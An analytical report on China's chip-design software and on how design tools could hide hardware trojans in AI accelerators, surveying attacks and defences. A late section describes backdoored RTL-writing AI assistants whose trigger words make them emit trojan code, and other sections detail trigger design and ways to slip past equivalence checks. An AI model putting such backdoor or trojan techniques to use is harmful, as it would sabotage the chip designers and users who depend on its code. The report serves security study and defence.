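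Buying the missing pieces has worked before. Synopsys has made more than 80 acquisitions, and its purchase of Avant! in 2002 gave it a complete flow from RTL to layout. But Synopsys bought all of Avant!, and with stakes of about 7%, Empyrean can't merge two place-and-route products into one or decide what their developers work on. Empyrean tried to buy Xpeedic outright, but the deal, announced in March 2025, collapsed that July.

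The broker whose note 中财网 summarises is more optimistic. It expects the alliances to produce a connected digital flow and then orders, because leading chip designers will test the tools together. That may happen, but brokers have an interest in selling the shares. 吴 and 胡 also recommend the sector, yet they still call the lack of a complete tool chain an obvious weakness. They count more than 100 Chinese tool companies, fewer than ten of which earn over 100 million yuan a year. The companies use different data formats and interfaces, so a design often cannot pass smoothly from one tool to the next.

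Qiyunfang, which is sometimes mentioned alongside these firms, belongs to SiCarrier, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment with ties to Huawei. In October 2025, Qiyunfang presented two design programs in Shenzhen, for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out the boards on which finished chips are mounted. These are useful for someone building a server, but they don't fill any of the gaps in the table.

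### Huawei's 14-nanometre claim and the tool chain of November 2026

Huawei has needed Chinese design tools longer than almost anyone, because it lost access to American ones in 2019. In early 2023 Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Huawei and Chinese vendors had together developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. He did not list the tools, but said Huawei would finish testing them that year.

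On 24 November 2026, at a Huawei forum in Beijing, the Hangzhou company Phlexing presented what it and Huawei call Tau EDA (韬EDA). Huawei had connected Phlexing's software with other Chinese tools and tried the chain on a real chip project. Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called this the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). If he is right, the tools that Xu announced in 2023 did not yet form a working chain.

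Phlexing's two products are sign-off tools. GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires in a layout, which determine how long signals take to travel. A wire with a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 100 femtofarads delays a signal by roughly 100 picoseconds, a tenth of a clock cycle on a one-gigahertz chip. A chip has billions of such wires, and if the tool miscalculates their resistance or capacitance, the finished chip may fail to run at its intended speed even though it passed every timing check.

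GloryBolt checks whether the power supply is adequate across the chip. An AI accelerator that draws 500 watts at 0.75 volts needs about 670 amperes. At that current, a resistance of one ten-thousandth of an ohm in the supply network lowers the voltage by 9%, which slows the gates and can cause errors. Power analysis therefore matters more for AI chips than for most others.

Huawei and Phlexing have also worked since 2024 on a joint process design kit meant to cover several manufacturing processes and chip structures. Their project added 27 product features in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and they plan 30 more for 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *国产芯片设计软件不再“各干各的”？* (2026).

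The published accounts do not identify the chip, its size or process generation, or the other tools in the chain. It is also unclear whether a foreign tool still did some of the work, whether anyone manufactured the chip, and how its speed and power compared with the same design made with American software. The presentation is good evidence that Huawei has a tool chain that runs, but weak evidence that the chain could produce a competitive AI accelerator.

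Some Chinese design tools are for stacked chips, where the American lead may be smaller. In May 2026 Huawei introduced its "Tau Scaling Law", a plan to improve chips by shortening the time signals take to travel, mainly by stacking circuits on top of each other. Huawei aims to match the 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031 without the lithography machines that China cannot buy. Peking University announced a prototype design tool for such chips a day later, and Empyrean soon added a product for checking stacked layouts. The analysts consulted in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) still expected Chinese vendors to find it very hard to catch up.

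### Why foundry files and bug reports are hard to replace

A rival with enough money could copy most of an American tool's features, but it would have more trouble getting the information that makes the tool accurate.

Some of that information comes from foundries. Developers can only correct a tool's predictions by comparing them with measurements from real chips, and they need new measurements whenever the process changes. 吴 and 胡 point out that foundries have little time for small, young vendors. A new tool therefore gets worse data, which makes it less accurate and less attractive to customers.

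The rest comes from customers. Each large design contains some arrangement of circuits that no developer thought of, and sooner or later one of these arrangements makes the tool crash or produce a bad result. The customer reports the fault, and the vendor fixes it and adds the case to a collection of tests that every later version has to pass. Synopsys has been collecting these cases for about forty years. A Chinese vendor can hire excellent programmers and still not know which ten thousand unusual cases it has yet to handle. Its customers know this, and few will risk a chip that costs tens of millions of dollars to develop on a tool that nobody has used for a similar chip.

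IP blocks add to the difficulty. According to 吴 and 胡, a designer who licenses a block from Synopsys or Cadence usually has to use that company's tools with it. UniVista and Primarius have both moved into IP blocks, partly to offer a similar package.

In 1986, when an embargo kept the latest foreign design software out of China, the government assembled more than 200 specialists from 17 organisations to write domestic tools. They finished the Panda system, a set of 28 tools, in 1993. It cost a tenth as much as foreign products, and 20 organisations used it to design nearly 200 chips. 吴 and 胡 estimate that China was then about five years behind. The embargo ended in 1994, American vendors arrived with discounts and free copies, and customers switched. Work on Chinese tools stalled for about fifteen years. Empyrean later inherited the Panda technology.

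So the export controls may have given Chinese vendors expert feedback they could not buy. Huawei has some of the most demanding chip designers in the world, and since 2019 they have had good reason to report faults to Chinese companies and wait for the fix. Phlexing's 64 new features in two years probably came from that kind of work. Most other Chinese designers can still buy American tools, though, and have less patience with faults in Chinese ones.

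### Could a Chinese AI accelerator do without foreign tools today?

A company could probably design a 14-nanometre chip using only Chinese tools if it accepted a slower chip and a longer schedule. Chinese tools exist for writing and testing the RTL, synthesis, layout and the final checks. Some are immature, and engineers would have to make up for that with manual work.

At 7 nanometres, which is about the finest generation that Chinese foundries make in volume, the answer depends on the part of the chip:

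- **The multiplication units** are the most promising part. An accelerator repeats the same unit thousands of times, so engineers can lay out one with great care and copy it, which puts less strain on a weak place-and-route tool.
- **On-chip memory** is also fairly safe, because engineers draw memory cells largely by hand and Empyrean's tools for this are mature.
- **The connections to external memory and to other chips** are less certain. The tools exist, but many designers buy these circuits as finished IP blocks, and the best-tested blocks are American.
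- **Assembling the whole chip** is the most doubtful step. Tens of billions of transistors have to meet their timing and power targets together, and this is where Empyrean itself says that Chinese software is behind.
- **The package** that joins the accelerator to its memory is doubtful too, given how many kinds of packaging tool have no mature Chinese version.

Huawei's chips are limited evidence of how far China's own design tools have come. In 2023, four years after losing access to American tools, the company released a phone with a new 7-nanometre processor, and it has since released new AI accelerators. Its engineers can clearly design advanced chips without a vendor's help, but they may have used old copies of American software for some steps, and an outsider cannot tell from the finished chip.

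There seems to be no public record of an advanced AI chip taken from RTL to layout with Chinese tools alone. A foundry could provide better evidence by certifying a complete Chinese flow for a named process, or a designer could do so by publishing the full list of tools used to design a chip that is on sale. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that most Chinese accelerators are still designed with at least one foreign tool. If that tool does the synthesis or the layout, it handles every gate on the chip, even if all the other tools are Chinese.

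## How could a design tool hide a circuit in a chip?

A dishonest design tool could add a circuit while translating a design from one form to the next, because nobody reads the result gate by gate. Getting the circuit past later checks is harder. Researchers have described and demonstrated such attacks since 2008, mostly on small circuits and with open-source tools. Their results suggest that ordinary checks are good at catching extra gates added by a synthesis tool, but weaker against changes made before the RTL exists or after the last comparison with it.

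Roy, Koushanfar and Markov (2008), in *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat*, describe the basic scheme, in which the tool recognises a circuit worth attacking and replaces it with a compromised copy. Encryption circuits are easy to recognise because public standards fix their constants and the order in which they shuffle bits. One of their examples is a random-number generator, which encryption relies on to resist many kinds of attack. Changing a single digit in one of the generator's constants can make its output repeat ten times sooner. They did not measure how much circuitry such changes add, but later researchers built and measured trojans of this general kind.

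### How small and how quiet a hidden circuit can be

A trojan can be designed to activate only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester who feeds the chip a billion random ones every second would need about 585 years, on average, to hit the right one. A week of testing would have roughly one chance in 30,000 of finding it. If the trigger were a 32-bit number, the same tester would need about four seconds on average.

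Simulation is much slower than a real chip. At a thousand inputs a second, even the 32-bit number would take about 50 days to come up. A short trigger could therefore go undetected through months of simulation, then go off within seconds when the first chips are run in the laboratory.

Triggers can also fire by accident. If ten thousand accelerators each processed a billion random 64-bit numbers a second, any given number would come up about every three weeks. Most real data is far from random, but encrypted data closely resembles random data, so even a 64-bit trigger might fire accidentally in a large data centre.

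A trojan can also use a counter as its trigger. Roy and colleagues suggest that a delay of several hours to several weeks would outlast even very rigorous testing. A counter needs no outside message, so it works in a data centre with no internet connection. But the trojan would also activate in the customer's laboratory if the chip ran there long enough.

The hidden circuit can be tiny. A trojan of 4,000 transistors makes up less than a ten-millionth of a chip with 50 billion. Recognising a fixed 64-bit number takes only a few hundred transistors, which leaves most of the 4,000 for the payload. The chip's total size would not reveal the trojan, since a small change in the synthesis settings alters that total by far more. Trojans in published experiments add a few per cent only because the host circuits are so small.

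### Synthesis

Much of a chip's control logic consists of state machines, circuits that move through a fixed set of states, such as "locked", "checking password" and "unlocked". Designers sometimes leave a few moves undefined because they should never happen. A malicious synthesis tool could define them, for example by adding a direct jump from "locked" to "unlocked".

Pilato, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis*, tried this on a machine with three states. They made one version with an extra jump and another with an extra state, and Cadence's equivalence checker, Conformal, flagged both as different from the RTL. Basu, Saeed and colleagues (2019), in *CAD-Base*, reviewed every class of design tool and rated the impact of a malicious synthesis tool as low because an equivalence checker can catch its changes. The exception is when the synthesis tool and the checker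 are malicious together, which is a real possibility for a customer who buys both from one vendor.

An attacker can also alter the cell library. Synthesis tools choose gates from the foundry's library, and an equivalence checker relies on the same library for each gate's function. Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025), in *SynFuzz*, altered an open-source library so that it misdescribed one cell's function and made the cell look unusually small. The synthesis tool then used the wrong gate hundreds of times in the arithmetic unit of the or1200, an open-source processor, and Conformal did not detect the error. In a more targeted version, they made the processor pass wrong data between its registers without increasing its area or power consumption.

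These faults are always active, though, and they show up when engineers simulate the netlist with a correct description of the cells. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes a stealthier version that needs a dishonest foundry. The library contains trojan cells that do nothing, and the foundry replaces them with working trojans during manufacture. The experiments covered an encryption core, an Ethernet controller and a circuit that moves data between memories. Both attacks rely on an altered library, so using an untampered synthesis tool offers no protection.

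Some teams start a step earlier, by describing an algorithm in the programming language C, which a high-level synthesis tool turns into RTL. Equivalence checking is little help against a trojan added at this step, because the later checks compare the netlist with the generated RTL. If both contain the trojan, the check passes. Checking the RTL against the C code is much harder, and designers mostly rely on simulation instead.

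Pilato and colleagues altered Bambu, an open-source high-level synthesis tool, so that it could add three kinds of trojan to small test circuits:

| Trojan | Effect once triggered | Added circuit area |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Correct results, up to 17% later | Under 1%, plus the trigger |
| Power drain | Correct results with up to 30% more power | From almost nothing to about 15%, plus the trigger |
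| Weakened encryption | Fewer rounds of scrambling (7 instead of 10 for the AES standard) | Under 3%, including the trigger |

The triggers added less than 4%. A counter set off the slowdown and the power drain after 65,536 runs, and a sequence of four rare inputs set off the weakened encryption. Every circuit gave correct results in simulation until it was triggered. The weakened encryption also needed an accomplice in the design company to mark the part of the code that counts the rounds.

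The slowdown resembles the undeclared licence check described earlier, which a government might want in a rival's AI chips. It is hard to catch because the chip never produces a wrong result. But this method can alter only the parts of a chip generated from C code, and engineers and IP suppliers probably write most of the RTL in a large accelerator.

### Place and route

Basu and colleagues consider place and route one of the most dangerous steps. The tool produces a layout for the factory and a netlist that the team uses for timing and equivalence checks. A malicious tool could put a trojan in the layout and leave it out of that netlist. In the process they describe, sign-off compares the layout with a second netlist from the same tool. That netlist would contain the trojan too, so the comparison would find no mismatch. They write that design teams never compare the two netlists with each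 other.

They probably overstate the danger. They write that no software can turn a layout back into a netlist, but sign-off tools such as Siemens's Calibre do so routinely. A team can then compare the extracted netlist with the one that passed the equivalence check. The trick would work only on a team that skips this comparison or runs it with rigged software.

Their experiments also did not plant a trojan in this way. They had no access to the source code of Encounter, Cadence's place-and-route tool, so they used scripts to imitate a malicious version. One target was the Arm Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor with about 23,000 gates. In one test they removed 38 pairs of connections from its power supply, which lowered the voltage in part of the chip. In another they forced wires to run close together, so that more of them could disturb each other's signals. Such changes would be sabotage.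 They may make the chip unreliable or force the factory to discard more of its output, but they don't give anyone control over the chip.

Pilato and colleagues doubt that trojans in the layout are practical. The tool must fit the trojan into empty space without enlarging the chip, and it must identify which of the many signals are useful. It also can't determine which tests the customer will run. A vendor that also supplied the synthesis tool would find useful signals more easily, because that tool takes the RTL, with all its names, as input.

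### Test logic

Design tools add register chains that let factory test equipment load and read the chip's registers, and they also add ports for debugging. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) lists a hidden debugging port among the things a compromised tool could add at this step. The port could expose whatever the registers hold, such as an encryption key.

This step is a good place to hide a circuit because the team expects it to add gates. The RTL often contains no test circuits, so engineers typically switch the test mode off for the equivalence check, which then covers only the chip's normal operation. They test that mode separately, but mainly to see that the chains work, so they could easily miss a port that opens only after a secret sequence. To use the port, however, an attacker generally needs access to the chip's pins or the software that controls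 them, which is difficult to get from another country.

Roy and colleagues point out that if a trojan is already in the design when software computes the factory's test patterns, the factory will test the trojan for manufacturing defects along with everything else. Someone could also alter the pattern software to leave gaps in the tests. Basu and colleagues altered an open-source program, Atalanta, to ignore some faults in small standard circuits, and its coverage of possible faults fell by at most 1.17%. A foundry could then put a trojan in the parts that the patterns no longer test, but the pattern software cannot add one by itself.

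### Verification

A rigged checker could help hide a circuit by approving a design that someone else has altered. Basu and colleagues showed this with SymbiYosys, an open-source program that tests whether a property holds for a set number of clock cycles. They used it on a Cortex-M0 processor with a deliberate fault. Checks over four or five cycles found the fault, but checks over three or fewer missed it. A rigged tool could therefore run only three cycles when an engineer requests five. An attentive engineer might become suspicious if the check took 27 seconds instead of 47, but a smaller time difference would be harder to spot.

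A check that no one has tampered with can also miss a trojan if it covers too few cycles. The full five-cycle check missed two trojans in another small processor because they needed more than 100 cycles to act.

Equivalence checkers also have bugs. *Who checks the checkers?* (Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic way to find them in checkers that compare C code with RTL. Testing of this kind has found 16 bugs in three major commercial checkers, and nine of the bugs could make a checker give a wrong result. A second checker from another vendor gives some protection, since the two are unlikely to share a bug or a dishonest owner.

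### Vendors, intruders and third parties

The tool's vendor is in the best technical position to hide a circuit. Basu and colleagues imagine a government using national security arguments to make a vendor ship tools that insert backdoors. The tool might start the attack automatically when it detected a suitable design, or an employee of the design company might trigger it with an undocumented command. Because each licence key is tied to one customer's server, a tool could in principle insert a backdoor at one company and work properly everywhere else.

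The vendor also has the most to lose, and Pilato and colleagues think a major one would run a high risk of detection. They instead envision a rogue employee who alters the regular updates sent to particular customers. The company's management might know nothing about it, and the customer could not easily tell the difference.

An intruder could instead alter the customer's copy of the tool. Roy and colleagues noted that open-source tools make this easier, because anyone can change the source code, build a new version and use it to replace the program at one site. With a commercial tool, the intruder could change the scripts that run it.

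The intruder might not need to tamper with the tool directly, since design tools include a lot of outside software. Hashmat and colleagues found that about 90% of the functions built into Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, came from outside libraries. Some of the libraries in the tools they examined hadn't been updated in more than ten years. They also built a model that combines known software attacks with known attacks on chips. It produced 717 possible attack paths, and they rated 60 of them highly feasible. The rating reflects strong evidence for the parts of each path, but they implemented only three of the 717 attacks. More than half of the 60 involve abusing access or disrupting systems, so the count is a poor measure of how easily an intruder could plant a trojan.

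A malicious design file, such as an IP block, can also let an intruder take over the computer that opens it. In *HeisenTrojans*, Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues (2023) looked for bugs that would allow this in six open-source tools. They report exploitable bugs in five of the six, and in one case demonstrated the attack by making the tool print a harmless message. The IP block itself produces a normal circuit, so inspecting the chip would not reveal the attack. The intruder could then use the computer to steal the design or tamper with the tools.

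Finally, a third party can exploit accidental bugs in a design tool without breaking into anything. In *Lost in Translation*, Solt and Razavi (2025) generated random circuits and looked for cases where design tools gave the same circuit different behavior. They found 31 new bugs in four open-source tools, 20 of which made a tool translate RTL incorrectly.

Suppose a contributor to a shared project writes RTL that should always produce 0, and connects it so that a 1 would open a backdoor. Anyone who reads the code correctly will conclude that the backdoor can never open. But a synthesis tool with a bug that turns the 0 into a 1 will produce a circuit with a working backdoor. A bug in the simulator can also hide a backdoor, by making harmful code look harmless while the synthesis tool translates it correctly.

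Solt and Razavi demonstrated the idea on two open-source processors. In CVA6, an ordinary program gained access to memory reserved for the operating system. In Ibex, the harmful code was in an outside IP block that passed verification and then broke the rules for communicating with the processor. They reported no increase in size. *Lost in Translation* explains that an attacker could combine such a bug with an ordinary rare trigger, so the backdoor would escape both code analysis and testing.

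Commercial tools may be harder to exploit in this way. Saravanan and colleagues took RTL that triggers ten known bugs in Yosys and ran it through synthesis tools from Synopsys and Cadence, which translated it correctly. But users had found those bugs in Yosys, so the test doesn't show that the commercial tools have no bugs of their own.

A Chinese company that switched to domestic tools would no longer have to trust an American vendor, but intruders and outsiders who exploit bugs could still harm it. The risk from bugs might even be greater, because younger tools have processed fewer unusual designs.

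### AI assistants that write chip code

The main vendors now offer AI assistants with their tools, and some of these assistants write RTL. This creates a new way to hide a circuit, because someone could train a model to write harmful code when a prompt contains particular words. The engineer who types those words may not know they are a trigger.

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes an attack called RTL-Breaker in which the trigger is an ordinary word. Asking for a "Verilog module" (Verilog is a common language for RTL) produces clean code, but asking for a "security Verilog module" produces code with a trojan. An engineer could use this wording by chance, most likely when working on a sensitive part of the chip. In one example the trojan takes up two lines, does not affect the module's normal function and passes every check in the test program.

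As with high-level synthesis, the trojan is in the RTL before equivalence checking begins, so the later comparisons treat it as part of the design. Engineers can at least read RTL, and they might notice two strange lines in a short module. They are less likely to notice if the assistant writes thousands of lines a day and another AI model reviews the code.

The attacker could be the vendor or someone who slipped poisoned examples into the model's training data. *RTLGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against such poisoning. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* offers another for customers who can use a model but cannot inspect its training data or retrain it, as is usual with a commercial assistant. This research shows that models for writing RTL can carry backdoors, but not that any vendor's assistant has one.

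### From small experiments to an AI accelerator

The Cortex-M0, one of the few commercial designs in these experiments, has 23,000 gates, or about 90,000 transistors at four per gate. An accelerator with 50 billion transistors is more than 500,000 times larger. The or1200, with about 64,000 cells, is nearly three times the size of the Cortex-M0 but still far smaller than an accelerator. The high-level synthesis tests used small functions such as a filter or an image decoder.

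A chip's size helps the attacker in some ways. The public test circuits are much smaller than industrial chips, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025). The paper describes a program that adds trojan-like patterns to large netlists, at places chosen by looking for wires whose values rarely change or are hard to observe. Leading machine-learning detectors failed to find the patterns. Such patterns are enough to test a detector, but a real attacker also needs the trojan to do something useful.

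Finding a useful target is probably the hardest part for a vendor. The experimenters knew their circuits in advance, or attacked encryption algorithms that look much the same in every chip. A vendor's tool would have to find, without an engineer's help, a target such as the circuit that controls the clock speed in an accelerator the tool's programmers had never seen. It would then have to add the trojan without missing a timing target or causing a fault that made the customer investigate. The vendor's own IP blocks would be easier targets, because the tool could recognise them in any customer's design.

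Better AI could weaken this obstacle. A model that can write RTL might also be able to identify the important parts of an unfamiliar design. An assistant that runs on the vendor's computers could do this without adding anything suspicious to the program on the customer's machines.

The vendor would also have to avoid discovery by every customer it attacked. If each customer had a 1% chance of noticing the trojan, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 10% if the vendor attacked ten customers, and close to 100% if it attacked 1,000. After one confirmed case, the vendor could lose its business in China, and customers elsewhere would have a reason to leave. An attack on a few chosen companies is therefore much more plausible than a trojan in every Chinese chip, and tests of the standard version of a tool might never reveal it.

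## How could a designer find a circuit that its tools had hidden?

The most effective check is to compare the tool's output with the RTL, using a checker from a different vendor. This should find most circuits that a synthesis or layout tool could add, even if their triggers are rare. The other checks are weaker against a tool that hides circuits, partly because researchers developed many of them to catch dishonest foundries.

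A foundry can alter some chips and leave others alone, so an inspector may be able to compare a suspect chip with a clean one. A circuit hidden by a design tool would be in the design files, so every chip would have it. But the designer still has the RTL, which was written before the tool ran, and may be able to compare the design files with that.

### Equivalence checking

An equivalence checker first pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. Only gates lie between one register and the next, so the checker can test, one pair at a time, whether the gates feeding the two registers could ever produce different values. It builds a logical formula that has a solution exactly when the two sides differ, then searches for a solution rather than trying inputs one by one. If there is none, the two sides match for every possible input.

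Making a trigger rare does not hide it from this method. Random testing could take centuries to hit a 64-bit trigger that the synthesis tool had added, but the checker searches for any input on which the two descriptions disagree. The trigger is such an input, so it may well appear in the error report. A trojan that counts to a million before acting needs its own registers, which have no counterpart in the RTL.

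Equivalence checking is weakest on multipliers, because two correct multipliers can add up their intermediate results in completely different orders, and proving that they match gets much harder as the numbers get wider. A checker that runs out of time reports an inconclusive result, which a team close to its deadline might waive. AI accelerators consist largely of multipliers. A worried team could make the synthesis tool keep each multiplication unit separate, prove one unit thoroughly and confirm that the others are copies. This makes the chip somewhat slower and larger, because the tool can no longer merge gates across the boundaries between units.

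Where a proof fails, simulation can catch some of what the proof would have found. The SynFuzz program by Saravanan and colleagues runs the RTL and the netlist on the same inputs and compares the results, then changes the inputs to reach untested parts of the circuit. It can catch a wrong gate that is always active, but it is unlikely to hit a 64-bit trigger by chance.

The comparison also has to include the netlist extracted from the finished layout, and the extraction software should come from a different vendor than the layout tool.

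### Security proofs

A security proof shows that a circuit obeys a single rule, such as never sending an encryption key to an output pin in readable form. Engineers can use one when they have no RTL to compare the circuit with, for example when an IP block arrives as a netlist.

In *EDA Tools Trust Evaluation Through Security Property Proofs*, Jin (2014) proposed judging design tools by proving security properties of their output. This method doesn't require the tool's source code, which a commercial vendor would be unlikely to share. In a trial on an encryption core, Jin proved that the netlist from Synopsys's Design Compiler was trustworthy. That is good evidence about one netlist, but a tool that tampered only with chosen customers' designs would pass the same trial.

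The proofs can catch only trojans that break a listed rule. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that they work well against trojans that leak secrets or overwrite critical memory, but less well against trojans that stop a chip from working. A hidden slowdown breaks no rule about secrecy, so an engineer would have to think of another rule to catch it, such as one requiring a multiplication unit with data waiting to start within four clock cycles. Some of the commercial programs the paper lists for this work come from Siemens and Cadence, so a designer that distrusts the main vendors has fewer to choose from.

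### Searches for rarely active logic

Trojan triggers stay inactive during most tests, so engineers can also look for logic that hardly ever changes value. Hu and colleagues examined a public test circuit, an encryption core with a trojan that leaks the key when one particular 128-bit message arrives. They prepared it for an FPGA, a chip made of small lookup tables that the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. One table in the trigger had only six inputs, yet its output never changed over 20,000 random tests. They then used formal proofs to recover the trigger condition. The owner of an FPGA can disable such a trojan by reconfiguring the table, but the owner of an ordinary accelerator can't.

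Chips without hidden circuits also contain a lot of logic that rarely switches, such as error handling, power management and factory test circuits. Attackers can build a trigger from several signals that each switch normally.

Some detectors use machine learning to pick out suspicious logic by how its gates connect. Popryho and colleagues tested three of them in 2025 on designs with up to 1.8 million nodes and 9.7 million connections. The detectors had been trained on a public collection of trojans in circuits of at most tens of thousands of gates. One of them, HW2VEC, could not process the four largest designs. On the second of the seven designs, it already did no better than chance at finding the rarest logic. NetVGE, which handled the large designs best, was only 49–70% accurate. It highlighted parts of the affected regions but did not pinpoint the triggers. A trigger and its payload can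 be far apart, and a detector that splits a large netlist into pieces to save memory may cut the path between them.

The same group has since built a better detector, described in *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026). It rewrites the netlist so that every gate is a two-input AND with optional inversions. It then learns which patterns of connections recur in the design and ranks every node by how unusual its connections are. It works without a clean reference or examples of trojans. The largest test design had 9.87 million nodes, 171 of them in trojans, and the top 10% of the ranking contained 90% of the trojan nodes.

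That top 10% is still 987,000 nodes, of which only about one in 6,400 belongs to a trojan. An engineer needs to recognise only one trojan node to raise the alarm, but would have to check a lot of harmless logic to find it. On the small public circuits, the top 10% contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the trojan nodes. The method also relies on engineers filtering out factory test circuits first, and those could include a hidden debugging port.

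### Test patterns, power and timing

Once the chips come back from the foundry, engineers can try to set off a trojan with inputs that repeatedly activate rarely activated wires. Developers of four such methods reported activating between 79% and 96% of trojans that they had placed at random among these wires. A real attacker would choose the locations carefully. Gohil and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to do that, and its trojans evaded this kind of test 47 times as often as randomly placed ones.

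Engineers can also measure a chip's power consumption or the delays along its wires, which can reveal a trojan that has not yet acted because its extra gates draw a little current and slow the wires they connect to. The program's trojans evaded power-based checks 211 times as often as random ones. The largest circuit in these experiments had around 200,000 gates. A small trojan would be far harder to notice in an accelerator, where ordinary differences between chips are much larger.

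If a design tool added the trojan, engineers have no clean chip to compare their measurements against. They could calculate the expected power from the netlist, but the netlist contains the trojan too. Test patterns don't require a clean chip, because the designer can work out the correct outputs from the RTL.

### Imaging the finished chip

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested whether an inspector could find altered cells by photographing a chip and comparing the images with its layout. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back until the cells were visible, which destroys the chip. They then took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and used software to match each cell to the design file.

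*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test on four real chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. The chips contained no trojans, so one team changed the design files. It made ten changes to each chip's files, so that the chip appeared to have four added cells and six replaced ones. The other team did not know where the changes were.

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. They caught all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms, and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. In total they had about 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. They hoped that cleaner samples and better pictures would fix the misses.

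In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures with a new method. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. The table compares the two methods on the replaced cells.

| Generation | Cells | Imaging time | 2023 method | 2026 method |
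|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 found, 136 false alarms | 6 of 6 found, 30 false alarms |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 found, 6 false alarms | 6 of 6 found, over 5,000 false alarms |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 found, 11 false alarms | 6 of 6 found, 16 false alarms |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 found, 343 false alarms | 6 of 6 found, 91 false alarms |

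The new method missed nothing, but the original test did not include the hardest replacements. At 28 nanometres, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. Four of the pairs consist of a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. In a layout of the Ibex processor, swapping two such cells gave every program the highest level of access. Cleaner pictures of the same kind would not expose the swap. The designer can avoid the problem by leaving out the nine cell types involved, a change that added only 0.013% to the chip's area.

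Both studies stop at 28 nanometres, and no comparable public study seems to cover the 7-nanometre generation that Chinese accelerators use. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. Imaging is also slow, since the 28-nanometre pictures covered slightly less than one square millimetre and took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about two and a half years to image a 600-square-millimetre accelerator.

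The evidence at 7 nanometres comes from a contest on preventing trojans, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues. In it, 23 designers in four teams tried to arrange layouts so that a foundry could not fit a trojan in. Three attackers still found ways to insert trojans into even highly optimised layouts.

All of this imaging assumes that the layout is clean. If the layout tool added the trojan, the layout and the chip both contain it, and pictures of the chip match the layout. Imaging can confirm that the foundry made what the designer sent, so it is useful only after the designer has checked the layout by other means.

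### Designs that assume the tools are dishonest

A chip can also check itself while it runs. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the synthesis tool, layout tool and foundry may all be untrustworthy, and that only the RTL and final system assembly are safe. For each block of logic, an extra circuit predicts a few check bits from the block's inputs. Another circuit calculates the same bits from the block's outputs and raises an alarm if the two sets differ.

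Fault-tolerant computers have long used this idea against random errors. An attacker who knows how the check bits work can alter the outputs without changing the bits, so TPAD randomises the code and leaves part of it for the owner to set after manufacture. The designer also runs the tools separately on the main circuit and the checking circuit, and a short trusted script joins the two layouts. A tool could tamper with either circuit, but it would lack the information needed to make the other match. In three trial designs, separating the circuits did not increase area or reduce speed.

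The checking circuits account for most of the overhead. On a general-purpose processor, they increased the area by 114–165%, more than doubling it, and the power by 34–61%. They caught 87.5–99.6% of simulated attacks that required no detailed knowledge of the design. A circuit for Fourier transforms, a common operation in signal processing, needed only 7.4% more area because a theorem makes the result easy to verify. On a data-compression chip that Wu and colleagues had manufactured, the checks caught 99.998% of emulated logic attacks, with no false alarms.

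Accelerators may be closer to the low end of the overhead range, since matrix multiplication has a similar shortcut. To check that AB = C, the chip can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. For 128-by-128 matrices, the full product takes about 2.1 million multiplications and the check about 49,000, or 2.3% as many. The check would need some tolerance for rounding errors, and the control logic around the multipliers would still need the kind of protection that adds more overhead.

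Such a shortcut checks only that the answer is correct. The few attacks that escaped detection on the compression chip made the compression worse without corrupting the data. A trojan that slowed an accelerator but left its results correct could also escape. TPAD also does not cover trojans that leak information through a hidden radio or through fluctuations in power use.

### A foreign netlist and a Chinese checker

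Suppose the Shanghai company from the first section synthesises its accelerator with Synopsys's Design Compiler and compares the netlist with the RTL in a Chinese equivalence checker. This protects the company much better than a checker from Synopsys would, because Synopsys could hide a circuit only by fooling or corrupting the checker's Chinese developer, which has every reason to catch it.

A Chinese checker can provide this protection even if Chinese synthesis tools are behind. A weak checker mostly slows the work, because it takes longer or leaves more comparisons inconclusive, but it doesn't make the chip slower or larger as a weak synthesis tool would. The company can therefore keep the foreign tool's performance without having to trust the tool as much.

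The protection depends on the two tools failing independently. If the synthesis tool makes a certain kind of error and each of two independent checkers misses it one time in a hundred, both will miss it one time in 10,000. If both rely on the same faulty file or piece of software, the second adds nothing. There are several things they might share:

- **The cell library.** Both tools rely on it.
- **The software that reads the RTL.** If both vendors licensed it from the same supplier, both tools could misread a line in the same way.
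- **Hints from the synthesis tool.** It can produce a file explaining how it rearranged the design, which speeds up the comparison. The checker has to prove each hint and not simply accept it.
- **The company's computers.** An intruder with enough access could alter both programs.

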